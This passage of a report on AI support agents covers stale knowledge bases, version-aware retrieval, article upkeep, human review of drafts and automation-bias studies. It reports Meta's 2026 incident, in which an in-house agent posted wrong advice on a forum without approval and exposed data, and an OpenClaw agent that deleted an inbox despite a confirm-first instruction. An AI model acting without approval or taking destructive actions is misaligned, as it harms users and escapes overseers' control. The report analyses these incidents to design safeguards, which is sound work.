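The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order depended on the model. When Llama 3.1 70B received only the current passage and the outdated one, 90% of its answers were perfect with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the older passage first, at 70% compared with 42%. A support desk should therefore retest the order before switching models.

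Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether each model could identify which passage was current and which was outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both correctly, 4% of its answers were harmful, compared with 73% when it got both wrong. Some of that gap may exist because certain questions are easier, but it is a reason to label each passage's status plainly rather than rely on the model to infer it from dates. Even when the model classified the outdated passage correctly, 36% of its answers were harmful if it misclassified the current one.

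The worst case is when the search finds only outdated material. The models then often gave a confident wrong answer, whereas they tended to express uncertainty when the search found neither a current nor an outdated answer. A stale article can therefore be worse for a support desk than a missing one. Without a VPN article, the agent would be more likely to send the accountant to a technician.

All three models date from 2024. The largest was the least affected, so today's stronger models probably cope better when they see both versions, though this experiment can't show how much better. Amazon's account suggests that a tool in use in 2026 could still be misled, but a single incident doesn't show how often this happens. A better model also helps little when the search returns only the old page, because instructions for a discontinued VPN program look the same as when they were correct. The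 model could notice an old date and add a warning, but it would have no correct procedure to offer.

Results from Wikipedia may overstate or understate the problem in a company wiki. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their outdated passages come from earlier versions of the same article, so they are very similar to the current ones. Outdated material at a company is more varied and includes old e-mails, copied instructions and slides. Some of it will be easier to recognise as old, while some will be harder because it has no date.

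### Preferring the newest page

The obvious remedy is to make the search favour recent pages. In the VPN example, the agent could multiply each similarity score by a weight that halves for every year since the last edit. The old article is 18 months old, so its weight is 0.5 to the power of 1.5, or about 0.35, and its score falls from 0.84 to 0.30. The new article's score stays at 0.79, so it now ranks first.

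Ouyang and colleagues tested a similar method on their collection of current and historical articles. Their search engine ranked documents by BM25, the word-matching formula that Purdue's assistant also uses, and reduced the scores of older documents along a bell-shaped curve.

| Search method | Current document in the top five | Outdated document in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Word search alone | 87.1% | 88.4% |
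| Word search with date weighting | 70.2% | 49.5% |

Without date weighting, the search was slightly more likely to return an outdated document than a current one. For every 1,000 questions, the weighting removed outdated documents from about 389 sets of results, but it also removed the current document from about 168, probably because many correct articles had not changed recently and newer articles on other subjects ranked above them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the agent does when it finds nothing useful. If it reliably hands the request to a technician, losing some correct pages causes delays but does little damage. An agent that guesses would give wrong answers in many of those cases.

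Better models for matching meaning didn't solve the problem. BGE-M3, one of the embedding models in the study, placed the current passage in its top five for 73% of questions and the outdated one for 55%. Adding a reranker, which reorders the candidates as Purdue's cross-encoder does, raised these figures to 78% and 57%. The reranker improved the search for passages on the right subject, including outdated ones.

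The date of the last edit is also a poor measure of whether a page is still correct. If a technician fixes the spelling of a colleague's name in the old VPN article, the page counts as new, its weight returns to 1, and its score of 0.84 again beats the correct article's 0.79. Moving a wiki to new software may reset the weight of every page at once, if the move stamps them all with the same date. The agent needs the date on which someone last confirmed the content, and few systems record that unless the company makes people review their articles.

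An old page may still be correct. Suppose the knowledge base has a three-year-old article on connecting a laptop to the meeting-room projectors, and the company still uses the same projectors. An employee's question matches the article with a similarity of 0.88, but the article's age reduces its score to 0.11. Last week's staff newsletter, which mentions in passing that someone has cleaned the projectors, has a similarity of 0.45 and ranks first. A milder weight would avoid this but would also do less to suppress the old VPN article. Networks, payroll systems and projectors change at different speeds, so no single rate of decay suits all of them.

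Some employees may also need the old instructions because they have old software. One of the accountant's colleagues may still have the previous VPN program because the current one conflicts with his tax software. His program has the Certificates menu, so he needs to import `vpn-2026.pem` through Settings and Certificates. The mixture of old and new instructions that would have misled the accountant is correct for him. Ranking instructions by date can't give both of them the right answer, because that depends on which VPN program each laptop has.

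### Searching by version

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) presents a search method for this kind of problem. Its example comes from Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. A user asks about the status of a function in version 15.14.0. A standard search returns passages from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2, which describe the function's status differently, and the model answers from the wrong version.

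VersionRAG records which version each passage belongs to. During indexing, a language model reads the opening pages of every document to find its title and version number. The software links successive versions of the same document, compares them, and stores a description of what changed. The language model later classifies each question by whether the user wants to know what a particular version contains, which versions exist, or what changed between them. If the question is about version 15.14.0, the software can search only passages labeled with that version.

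The team wrote 100 questions about 34 documents from three software projects and compared VersionRAG with standard retrieval. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers reviewed its grades. These are the results with the strongest of the three language models they tried, DeepSeek-R1 70B, converted from percentages into numbers of correct answers:

| Type of question | Questions | Standard retrieval | VersionRAG |
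|---|---|---|---|
| Content that doesn't depend on the version | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Content of a particular version | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| What changed between versions | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 90 |

Almost all of the gain comes from questions that depend on the version. On the other 40, the two methods are practically equal. This suggests that VersionRAG's gain came from the version labels and not simply from better search overall. A support desk would therefore gain little if few of its questions depend on a version. GraphRAG, which has a language model extract a network of concepts from the documents, answered 64 of the 100 questions correctly. Its network included versions but didn't record how one followed another.

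Questions about changes remained the hardest. Some concerned a change that no document announces, such as the release in which a function disappeared. Answering them requires detecting that something is missing from the newer document. VersionRAG answered six of ten such questions, and the other methods answered at most one. An employee who asks where a menu has gone is asking the same kind of question.

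The advantage also depends on the language model. With GPT-4o mini, VersionRAG answered 79 questions correctly, compared with 53 for standard retrieval. With the small Llama 3 8B, it answered 55, compared with 47. This is partly because the model has to recognise what kind of question the user is asking, which DeepSeek-R1 did correctly 92% of the time and Llama 76%. An organisation that has to run small models on its own machines, as Purdue does, could therefore expect a smaller benefit. All three models are old as of October 2026, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

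The test is small, and VersionRAG's designers wrote the questions themselves. They acknowledge that the method may fail if a document doesn't give its version near the beginning or uses dates and code names instead of version numbers. Many wiki pages have no version at all. A wrong version label misdirects every later search until someone corrects it or rebuilds the index.

Employees also seldom give a version number, such as 15.14.0, when they ask for help. The accountant says only that her VPN has stopped working. An IT support agent can often find the version itself, since many companies keep an inventory of the software on each laptop. It could look up the version of her VPN program, search only the articles for that version, and do the same for her colleague with the older program. If the inventory has no entry, the agent should ask the employee for the version or hand the request to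 a technician.

The lookup helps only if the articles have labels to match. When the network team published its new certificate page, it could have marked the old one as replaced, or noted that the menu instructions still apply to the previous program. Either label would take the person who made the change a minute or two. A search engine that has only the text and date of each page can't reliably determine whether the old instructions still apply.

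## How Microsoft keeps its employee agent's knowledge current

Labelling one article by version or status takes a minute or two, but a large company has to keep the labels correct on hundreds of thousands of articles. Microsoft has published several accounts of how it does this for its Employee Self-Service Agent, which answers its staff's questions about IT, human resources (HR) and office services and can carry out some tasks. Microsoft also sells the agent, so these accounts are partly advertising. They are still useful because Microsoft admits to a failure in them and describes how it fixed the problem.

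### Sources, stages and live support

Microsoft (2026) gave the agent about 250,000 vetted knowledge base articles and 15 to 20 internal SharePoint sites with policies and instructions. The agent also receives the employee's country and device, so it can leave out Mac instructions for someone with a PC.

Microsoft's *The case for AI in employee assistance*, a guide for companies planning a similar rollout, recommends listing all existing content, fixing whatever is outdated or duplicated before the agent gets it, and assigning the content to owners who know the subject. Microsoft took the most care with its "golden prompts", the 20 or so topics that generate up to 80% of employees' questions. Each has an expected answer that the company can test against. HR staff also rated the agent's answers by hand, according to an earlier Microsoft account, which doesn't give the ratings.

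Before a new return-to-office policy, Microsoft had its Copilot assistant gather the verified HR material into one document for the agent. The guide reports that satisfaction with answers on that subject rose from 85% to 98%. Microsoft doesn't state how many employees gave ratings or over what period, and an employee can be satisfied with a wrong answer. An improvement is plausible, though, because the agent no longer had to piece the policy together from many pages.

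Microsoft rolled out the agent for HR questions first and added IT and office services later. The rollout started in the United Kingdom and Canada, moved to India, and then reached the United States and the rest of the world. By Microsoft's count, more than 300,000 employees and vendors in 103 countries and regions had access before the public release in November 2025. Microsoft's *Employee Self-Service (ESS) Agent Adoption Guide* suggests that customers start with a small pilot in which the agent only looks up information in one source, then add actions and handoff to live staff in a second phase. Handoff probably belongs in the first phase, because the agent has had the least testing then.

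In Microsoft's own version, the agent can suggest live help when it can't solve a problem, and the employee can also ask for it. The employee then chooses between opening a ticket and talking with a technician, who receives the chat history and can see what the employee has already tried.

Microsoft wants the agent to reduce tickets by 40%, and the guide reports "solid progress" towards this target without giving a number. Microsoft also plans to remove the e-mail address that employees have used to ask HR for help, which may by itself lower the ticket count. In Europe North, a region of 21 countries, the agent handled more than half of all support interactions after six months. Microsoft based this on a count by channel from October 2025 to March 2026, which measures use rather than solved problems. Some of the growth in use presumably came from an older chatbot that the company was replacing.

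### An answer for the wrong country

In the smaller countries of Europe North, the agent sometimes wrongly used policies from the United States or another unrelated country when no local content existed. Microsoft doesn't report how often this happened.

A search that ranks passages by similarity can easily produce this error. Suppose an employee in Romania asks how to replace a broken laptop, and nobody has written a Romanian article. The American article is then the closest match, and the agent tells her to order from a supplier that doesn't deliver to Romania. The article is up to date and correct for American staff, so a preference for newer pages wouldn't help. The knowledge base lacks one article, and the agent has misapplied another. Each fault needs its own repair, and so does stale content:

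| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | No article covers laptop replacement in Romania | Write one, and hand such requests to a technician until it exists |
| Misapplied content | The agent gives the Romanian employee the American article | Label the article "US only" and filter the search by the employee's country |
| Stale content | The Romanian article names a supplier that the company dropped in June | Correct or withdraw the article and update the index |

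A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. If an editor thinks the American article is out of date and rewrites it for Romania, it becomes wrong for employees in the United States. If he only adds the country label, the Romanian employee gets no answer, which is safer than a wrong one but doesn't help her get a laptop.

Microsoft's staff labelled content by country, revised articles and filled gaps. They identified what needed work from thousands of employee comments and from regional representatives, who reported problems with language and local relevance. Employees can also flag a bad answer in the chat, and the flag goes to a team that maintains the knowledge base. The support group dealt first with quick fixes and with gaps that had a large effect. David Finney, a director of IT service management, says the result was "a far more reliable assistant", but Microsoft gives no error rate from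 before or after the changes.

Microsoft reports that in Europe North "we needed to overhaul the content that the agent relies on," although its adoption guide tells customers that they don't need to completely overhaul their existing knowledge base. A company that buys the agent should budget for an overhaul.

Filtering by country can also hide useful articles. A filter that admits only articles marked "Romania" would exclude password instructions that apply everywhere, so those need a label for all countries. An employee from the Romanian office on a three-month assignment in London may need the British printer instructions but the Romanian leave policy.

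### An upkeep cycle for one article

Microsoft's guides recommend owners, regular reviews, version control and a way to undo changes. For the article on installing the VPN certificate at the accountant's company, a full cycle might look like this:

1. An engineer on the network team owns the article, and his name is on it. If he leaves, his manager has to name a successor before IT closes his account.
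2. He records which countries, devices and versions of the VPN program the article covers, when someone last tested the instructions, and when they expire. A certificate has a known end date, so the article can have the same one. After that date, the agent stops using it.
3. Before the team replaces the certificate, it files a change request. The form lists every article linked to the VPN gateway, and the team can't close the request until the owner has updated or confirmed each one.
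4. Software updates the index when the new certificate goes live. If it did so on the Friday before, employees would spend the weekend looking for a file that didn't exist yet.
5. The owner removes the old page and hunts for copies in slides, PDFs and past tickets. A search for `vpn-2025.pem` will find most of them.
6. The support desk reruns its test questions, including the accountant's message and one from her colleague with the older program. The owner has to update the expected answers too, or the test will reward the old file name.
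7. When a technician solves a VPN problem that no article covers, a language model drafts one from the handoff and the ticket. The owner tries the instructions and approves, corrects or rejects the draft.

Expiry dates involve a compromise, because some articles will still be correct when they expire. An article on the meeting room projectors needs only a warning that nobody has checked it lately, but one on recovering an encrypted laptop should be hidden until someone has tested it.

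The labels in the second step also depend on the company's inventory of devices and software. If the inventory is wrong, the agent will consistently pick the wrong article. In IT Brew's *How automation is impacting the help desk*, Craig Mackereth of the support company Rimini Street warns that automation built on outdated records ends up "doing the wrong thing faster".

The quality of a draft made from a handoff depends on the ticket. Noel Temena, who runs an IT training platform, told IT Brew that he has seen technicians diagnose and fix a problem with an AI tool and then record only the fix, leaving out how they found the cause and what the AI did. If a ticket records only "reinstalled certificate", the draft will lack the symptom that pointed to the certificate, and the agent may recommend a reinstallation to everyone whose VPN fails. Temena advises pasting as much of the AI conversation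 as possible into the ticket. That preserves the diagnosis but also every wrong guess, so the text needs the same kind of rewriting as Purdue's old tickets before an agent uses it.

### What technicians notice when they use an article

Support desks had a method for keeping their knowledge bases current long before language models. The Consortium for Service Innovation, a non-profit alliance of service organisations, began developing Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS) in 1992. Technicians who follow KCS write and correct articles while they solve tickets.

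The Consortium for Service Innovation's *The Solve Loop* covers work on individual tickets. A technician searches for an existing article before working out a solution, and records a new one if there is none. If an article is wrong or unclear, she has to "flag it or fix it". She fixes it if she is confident and has a KCS licence (permission to edit), and otherwise flags it for someone else. The Consortium's *The Evolve Loop* describes a second set of practices, for finding patterns across many tickets. Under these practices, each article also has a state that shows its audience, how much confidence it deserves and who controls it. A company could use these states to let technicians try a new draft before the agent is allowed to answer from it.

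The method's slogan is "reuse is review". A technician who follows an article to fix a laptop will notice that a menu has disappeared. An agent that answers from the same article 500 times provides no such check, because nobody who knows the system reads the article. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?* extends the method to cases in which software asks or answers the question, but the articles still need another source of review.

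Technicians also now see mostly the requests that the agent couldn't handle. They can tell from these which articles are missing, but they rarely find out when the agent confidently used a wrong article, especially if the employee gave up or found a workaround. A desk therefore has to sample sessions by article and ask an expert to follow the instructions, a check that technicians used to make as part of their normal work.

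### How quickly a knowledge base goes wrong

If 2% of the correct articles in a knowledge base became wrong each month, the share of wrong articles after *t* months without review would be 1 − 0.98^*t*, or about 21.5% after a year. The 2% rate is invented to show how errors build up.

If owners correct each article every *T* months and spread the reviews evenly over time, the average share is 1 − (1 − 0.98^*T*) / (0.0202 × *T*), where 0.0202 is the continuous monthly rate.

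| Time between reviews | Average share of wrong articles | Share wrong just before a review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 6 months | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| 12 months | 11.2% | 21.5% |

A review every six months thus keeps the average at about 6%, but for 250,000 articles it means 500,000 reviews a year. At ten minutes each, these would take about 83,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 50 people.

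Change triggers reduce that work. If three-quarters of the errors come from system changes and each trigger leads to a correction on the same day, only 0.5% of articles go wrong unnoticed each month. Even a yearly review would then keep the average share of wrong articles at about 3%.

Reviewing popular articles more often than others also helps. For example, a company might have a knowledge base of 1,000 articles that its agent uses 10,000 times a month, with 8,000 of those uses going to the 100 most popular articles. The company can do 2,000 reviews a year. If it reviews every article twice a year, 5.8% of the answers, or about 580 a month, come from a wrong article. If it instead reviews the 100 popular articles eight times a year and the other 900 every nine months, it still does 2,000 reviews a year, but bad answers fall to about 290 a month. On average, 1.5% of the popular articles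 and 8.6% of the others are then wrong.

If an article goes wrong at rate *r* and someone reviews it *f* times a year, it is wrong for about *r*/(2*f*) of the time. Multiplying this by its number of uses *u* and the harm *h* of each wrong answer gives the expected damage, *urh*/(2*f*). For a fixed number of reviews, the total damage across all articles is lowest when one more review would prevent the same damage on every article, which happens when *f* is proportional to the square root of *u* × *r* × *h*. An article used 36 times as often as another, with the same *r* and *h*, should therefore get six times as many reviews.

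Harm counts in the same way. Very few people may read the article on recovering an encrypted laptop, but a wrong step could destroy someone's files. If that is 100 times as bad as wasting half an hour, the article should get ten times as many reviews as an equally used article on printers. A list of golden prompts based only on how often people ask would leave out laptop recovery.

### Flags from support staff at Airbnb

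Support staff handling a case are well placed to notice when a correct article doesn't reach the person who needs it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Airbnb's customer support. The "agent" in the title is a human. Forty support workers each received two draft replies from a language model. They chose the better one, noted whether they would use it and why, and rated the relevance of the articles behind it. They also flagged missing knowledge, such as a policy the search hadn't found or a practice nobody had written down.

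A language model and human reviewers then compared these notes with what the worker had told the customer. The notes were incomplete if, for example, the worker had mentioned a refund amount without flagging its source. The team used notes from more than 5,000 cases to retrain the models that search, rank and write. An update now took weeks instead of the three months it took when people labelled past conversations in spreadsheets and a separate program.

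| Measure | Original models | Retrained on old-style labels | Retrained on live notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight that are relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Correctness of replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Overlap between the model's citations and the human's | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Staff also used the drafts 4.5% more often than before. The gains over old-style labels are small, and the test cases came from the live notes, which may favour the models trained on those notes. Citations remained poor despite a 38% improvement. The overlap between the model's citations and the human's was 0.134, slightly less than if each had cited four documents and they had shared only one.

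In a separate experiment with about 2,000 cases, the timing of the notes made little difference, except for notes that flagged missing knowledge. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of those flags when staff made them during the case, and with 63.9% when staff made them afterwards. People seem to forget which fact they had to look up. A technician who takes over from the agent should therefore flag any missing knowledge before closing the ticket.

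It is unclear how much staff time the annotation takes. Zhao and colleagues report that staff who annotated about 11 cases a day stayed as productive as colleagues who annotated none. Each of the four steps took a median of one to two minutes, or about an hour a day for all four. But a few cases took much longer, and the average times add up to nearly 16 minutes per case, or almost three hours a day. Some of that may be time when the form was open but not being worked on. An IT support desk could ask only for the missing-knowledge flag, which took a median of 1.6 minutes.

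The trial also had no label for stale content. An outdated VPN article is still relevant to a question about the VPN, and a worker who marked it as relevant would train the search to return it more often. Retraining also doesn't supply missing articles. Each flag should go to the article's owner as well as into the training data.

### A model that rewrites the agent's instructions

*SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated approach for Alibaba Cloud's customer support. The agent drafts replies using a "skill", a set of text files with background facts, procedures for common cases and descriptions of the tools the agent may use. A human support engineer decides whether to send each reply.

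SkillForge improves the skill in rounds. A language model grades the agent's replies by comparing them with experts' replies in past tickets. A second model examines each poor reply for faults in knowledge, tool use, clarifying questions and style. Software groups the faults, another component traces them to particular lines of the skill, and another rewrites those lines and saves a new version.

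In one example, the agent told a customer that a valid storage setting was invalid and had to be changed, when the problem was actually the response from the customer's own server. The mistake was attributed to the skill's incorrect description of the setting. The plan was to correct the description and have the agent check the server's response first.

The team tested the process on 1,883 tickets from five product areas. It sorted them by date, used the first three quarters of them for three rounds of rewriting and kept the last quarter for the test, so that every test ticket was newer than those used for rewriting. Purdue's random split did not ensure this. The share of replies consistent with the expert's rose by 11.0 percentage points for skills that human experts had written, 9.2 for skills that a model had built from old tickets, and 11.6 for generic ones. The judge agreed with human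 experts on over 90% of a sample, though, like Purdue's judges, it compared answers with old replies.

Faults in tool use, questions and style kept declining, but knowledge faults stopped declining after the first round. Liu and colleagues explain that experts sometimes contradicted one another in similar tickets and often left out their reasoning, so the rewriting model couldn't recover it from the text. Temena sees the same gap in help desk tickets. The team also kept rare facts out of the skill and left the agent to look them up in articles, which someone still has to maintain.

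People review SkillForge's replies, but Liu and colleagues describe no step in which anyone approves a rewrite. Reviewing replies is a weak substitute because an engineer sees one reply at a time and may accept a sentence that looks reasonable, while the altered line affects every later ticket of that kind. An IT support agent that answers employees directly lacks even this check.

Approving rewrites would take far less work than approving replies. The plan in the storage example grouped the faults from 108 poor replies into three sets of changes, each with its location and reasons. The storage system's owner could read that plan in a few minutes, whereas nobody can read Airbnb's retrained models that way. The owner should also look for outdated lines that the process left in place. The rewriting model is instructed never to delete working content, so it may keep an outdated rule that looks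 correct until someone follows it.

The owner would also need to protect handoffs. SkillForge's judge marks a reply as inconsistent if it tells the customer to contact human support. Every procedure in a model-built skill starts with a route to a person for cases the agent can't solve, but repeated rewriting to avoid that mark could make the agent less likely to hand off. The test questions should therefore include some for which a handoff is the right answer, and the owner should reject any rewrite that makes the agent try to answer them itself.

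## Meta's 2026 incident and an answer posted without review

At Airbnb and Alibaba Cloud, a person decides whether to send each drafted reply to a customer. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta posted its answer on an internal forum without a person's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for about two hours Meta staff could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. The forum was for engineers to help one another rather than for IT support, but a technician who asks an agent to analyse somebody's ticket is doing much the same thing.

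### What happened on the forum

The Information first reported the incident after seeing internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on a forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent, which resembled OpenClaw (open-source software that lets a language model act on a person's behalf), replied in the thread without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the reply, and it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post it.

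The advice was wrong, and acting on it opened the data to unauthorised employees. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest level of severity.

The accounts differ on who followed the advice. Gupta, in *Meta AI agent goes rogue, leaks sensitive company and user data*, relays a TechCrunch report that the employee who had asked the question did, and Techzine reports the same. The Verge mentions only "an employee". Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, leaves out the forum and says an engineer asked the agent directly. The forum version is more credible because it rests on Meta's own documents. The Verge reports that the exposure lasted "almost two hours", while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says "over two hours". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the case to 18 March, but The Verge placed it in the week before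 its report, so 18 March is probably when the news came out.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public. Both statements concern what people did with the data, and neither rules out that unauthorized people could access it.

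Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, also defended the agent, telling The Verge that it had only answered a question. He said that a footer identified the reply as automated and that the employee's own response in the thread showed they knew this. He added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

He has a point, since a person made the change, with that person's own permissions. But people who ask for help usually do so because they don't know the answer themselves. Readers could see from the footer that software had written the reply, but not whether anyone had checked it, and on a forum for colleagues many would assume that somebody had. Posting the reply was also an action, because it turned a private draft into advice that anyone in the thread could follow.

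### Three separate failures

Meta has not published the question, the answer or the change, so the following support case is invented. A manager reports that a new colleague can't open a shared folder of salary reviews. A technician asks the agent to analyse the ticket, and it drafts advice to set the folder's access to "anyone in the company". This would solve the new colleague's problem, but it would also let 40,000 other people open the folder.

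The first failure at Meta was that an agent with permission to draft could also post. A support desk can separate drafting from posting in software. One function, `draft_reply`, puts text on the technician's screen, and another, `send_reply`, delivers it to the employee. The agent can call only `draft_reply`. The technician's send button calls `send_reply` under the technician's login. The software should also store the exact text the technician approved and refuse to send any other version, so that the agent can't change its answer after approval.

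Telling the agent to ask first is a much weaker safeguard. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her e-mail and told it to confirm with her before taking any action. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, she said it deleted her entire inbox anyway. Gupta quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her instruction was only text in the model's input and didn't remove the agent's permission to delete.

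The second failure was that the advice was wrong. The agent may have relied on an outdated page, as at Amazon, or the model may have made something up. The fix depends on which it was, but in either case, a draft visible only to the engineer would have given that person a chance to catch the mistake.

Finally, no other check stopped the change before it exposed the data. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." In the salary case, the storage system could require the folder owner's approval for any change that opens a folder to more than 100 additional people. That rule would work even if the technician had approved the draft without reading it.

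### How well people check AI advice

Approval would have helped at Meta only if the engineer had noticed the error. Support companies have had people choose what to send since the early days of these assistants. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who supported customers of a business software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed their chats and suggested replies they could ignore or edit. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who didn't yet.

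Access to the assistant let staff resolve 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled staff 30% more. The most skilled staff became only slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell a little, yet they followed the suggestions more closely over time. This suggests that experts who are free to refuse a suggestion won't always refuse one that is worse than what they would have written.

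A later trial recorded what staff did with each draft. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on 5,940 people in their first year in Alibaba's customer service for online shoppers. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could send a draft unchanged with one click, but had to copy it into the chat box to edit it. They sent drafts unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. Over the four weeks, unchanged use rose steadily and editing stayed about the same.

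This could mean that people had stopped checking, or that most drafts were fine. The outcomes don't show which. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the best-rated fifth of staff, using the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues doubt that blind trust was the reason, because these staff used the drafts less than others. They think the drafts disrupted how the best staff handled several chats at once.

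To measure directly how well people check AI output, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check suggested carbon dioxide emissions figures against tables in company reports. The participants believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers controlled which ones were wrong. They also randomly varied conditions such as whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

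People who had to supply the correction flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was each person's attitude to AI, which the team had measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. The participants were online workers with no stake in the reports, and a technician who will have to fix the problems a mistake causes may be more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

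Experience helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
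|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem for much of IT support, because reading a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a technician can often look up who has access to a folder. Still, it would be rash to assume that an approval step catches nearly every error.

### What a useful review requires

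The reviewer has to know the system the answer is about. A technician who mostly repairs printers may not realise that "anyone in the company" includes contractors, so the software should send the salary draft to someone who manages storage. The manager who asked the question is a poor reviewer for the same reason. A consent prompt on an employee's device also gives limited protection, because the employee may not know the system either.

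She also needs to see the passages the agent used, with the date someone last confirmed them, and the effect of the proposed change. The effect should be shown as a plain comparison, such as "12 people can open this folder now; 40,012 could after the change." Ordinary software should calculate those numbers from the storage system, because a model that got the setting wrong would probably get its effect wrong too.

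A long explanation from the model is no substitute for review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that looks for security flaws, summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much. Explanations reduced this overreliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. The two numbers in the salary case take seconds to check, while four paragraphs on folder permissions could take longer to check than the ticket would take to solve.

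*Trusting the Tool* also distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the aid didn't flag. If the salary draft leaves out what is in the folder, the reviewer may not think to ask. One remedy in that research is to have people decide before they see the recommendation. The technician would write "add one person to the folder's group" before opening the draft, which would make the difference obvious. This takes her nearly as long as answering the ticket herself, so it is practical only for risky changes.

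Time matters for ordinary drafts as well. A technician who is given 100 drafts an hour has 36 seconds for each, regardless of the desk's policy on careful review. She must also be able to reject a draft without penalty. If "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a form where she has to enter the right answer, the desk recreates the condition in which Beck and colleagues' participants let more errors through. Rejecting should also take one click and send the ticket to the normal queue for a technician to solve.

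A support desk can test whether its reviews work by planting drafts with known errors. It might mix 20 of these into a month's work and block them from reaching employees. If reviewers reject 12, their catch rate is about 60%, although 20 drafts give only a rough estimate.

### Reviewing finished sessions

Many answers will go out without approval, so a support desk also has to inspect some of them afterwards. Reviewers can estimate the overall error rate from a random sample because every session has the same chance of being selected. If they find 6 harmful answers in 300 random sessions, the best estimate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%.

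Finding none is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share *p* of all sessions contains a harmful answer, the chance that *n* random sessions contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a sample of 300 sessions contains no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 harmful answers in 10,000 sessions. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of sessions sampled. To lower it to 0.1%, the desk would need about 3,000 sessions with no harmful answers, which would take 500 hours to review at ten minutes each.

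The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read. If they recognise only half, the sample effectively counts as 150 sessions, and the limit rises to about 2%, or 200 in 10,000. A desk can use the planted errors to roughly estimate how much to adjust.

Targeted samples are better than random ones for finding rare harm. Suppose a month's 10,000 sessions contain 50 harmful answers, 40 of them in the 400 sessions where the agent gave advice about access to data. A random sample of 300 sessions would find one or two of the 50 on average. If the desk instead took 200 sessions from those 400 and 100 from the rest, it would find about 20 on average.

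The desk picked sessions where it expected trouble, so those 20 don't mean that 7% of all answers are harmful. It has to estimate the harmful share of each group separately and weight the results by group size. Even if all 100 sessions sampled from the other 9,600 are clean, up to about 3% of that group, or some 280 answers, could be harmful. Part of the sample should stay random, because a desk that checks only the sessions it suspects can't find out that it suspects the wrong ones. Language models can screen far more sessions than people can, but Purdue's test showed how misleading their grades may be.

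Reopened tickets are another signal, and they cover every session without taking reviewers' time. Alibaba measured repeat contacts about the same problem within three days. This measure also suits IT support, provided that the desk links a new ticket to the old one when an employee doesn't reopen it. The raw rate means little by itself, since 38% of customers in the Alibaba data came back within three days. Comparing it with the rate for similar tickets that technicians handled alone, as the trial did with its control group, shows whether the agent made a difference. Ratings can't replace this measure, since they rose in the trial while repeat contacts stayed about the same.

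Reopened tickets are a late signal, and they miss the kind of harm that occurred at Meta because they reveal only fixes that failed. In the salary case, the new colleague can now open the folder, the manager is satisfied, and nobody reopens the ticket. The fix exposes the salaries of 40,000 people's colleagues, but it will look like a success until somebody inspects the change.

### The cost of reviewing everything

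An agent can still save time when a technician has to approve every answer. If technicians would need 15 minutes to answer each of the 10,000 requests themselves, the work would take 2,500 hours a month. Checking the agent's answers for three minutes each would take 500 hours. The staff that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also decided what to do with every suggestion, and they still resolved more issues. But full review means that no employee gets an immediate answer, even one who only wants to connect to the printer.

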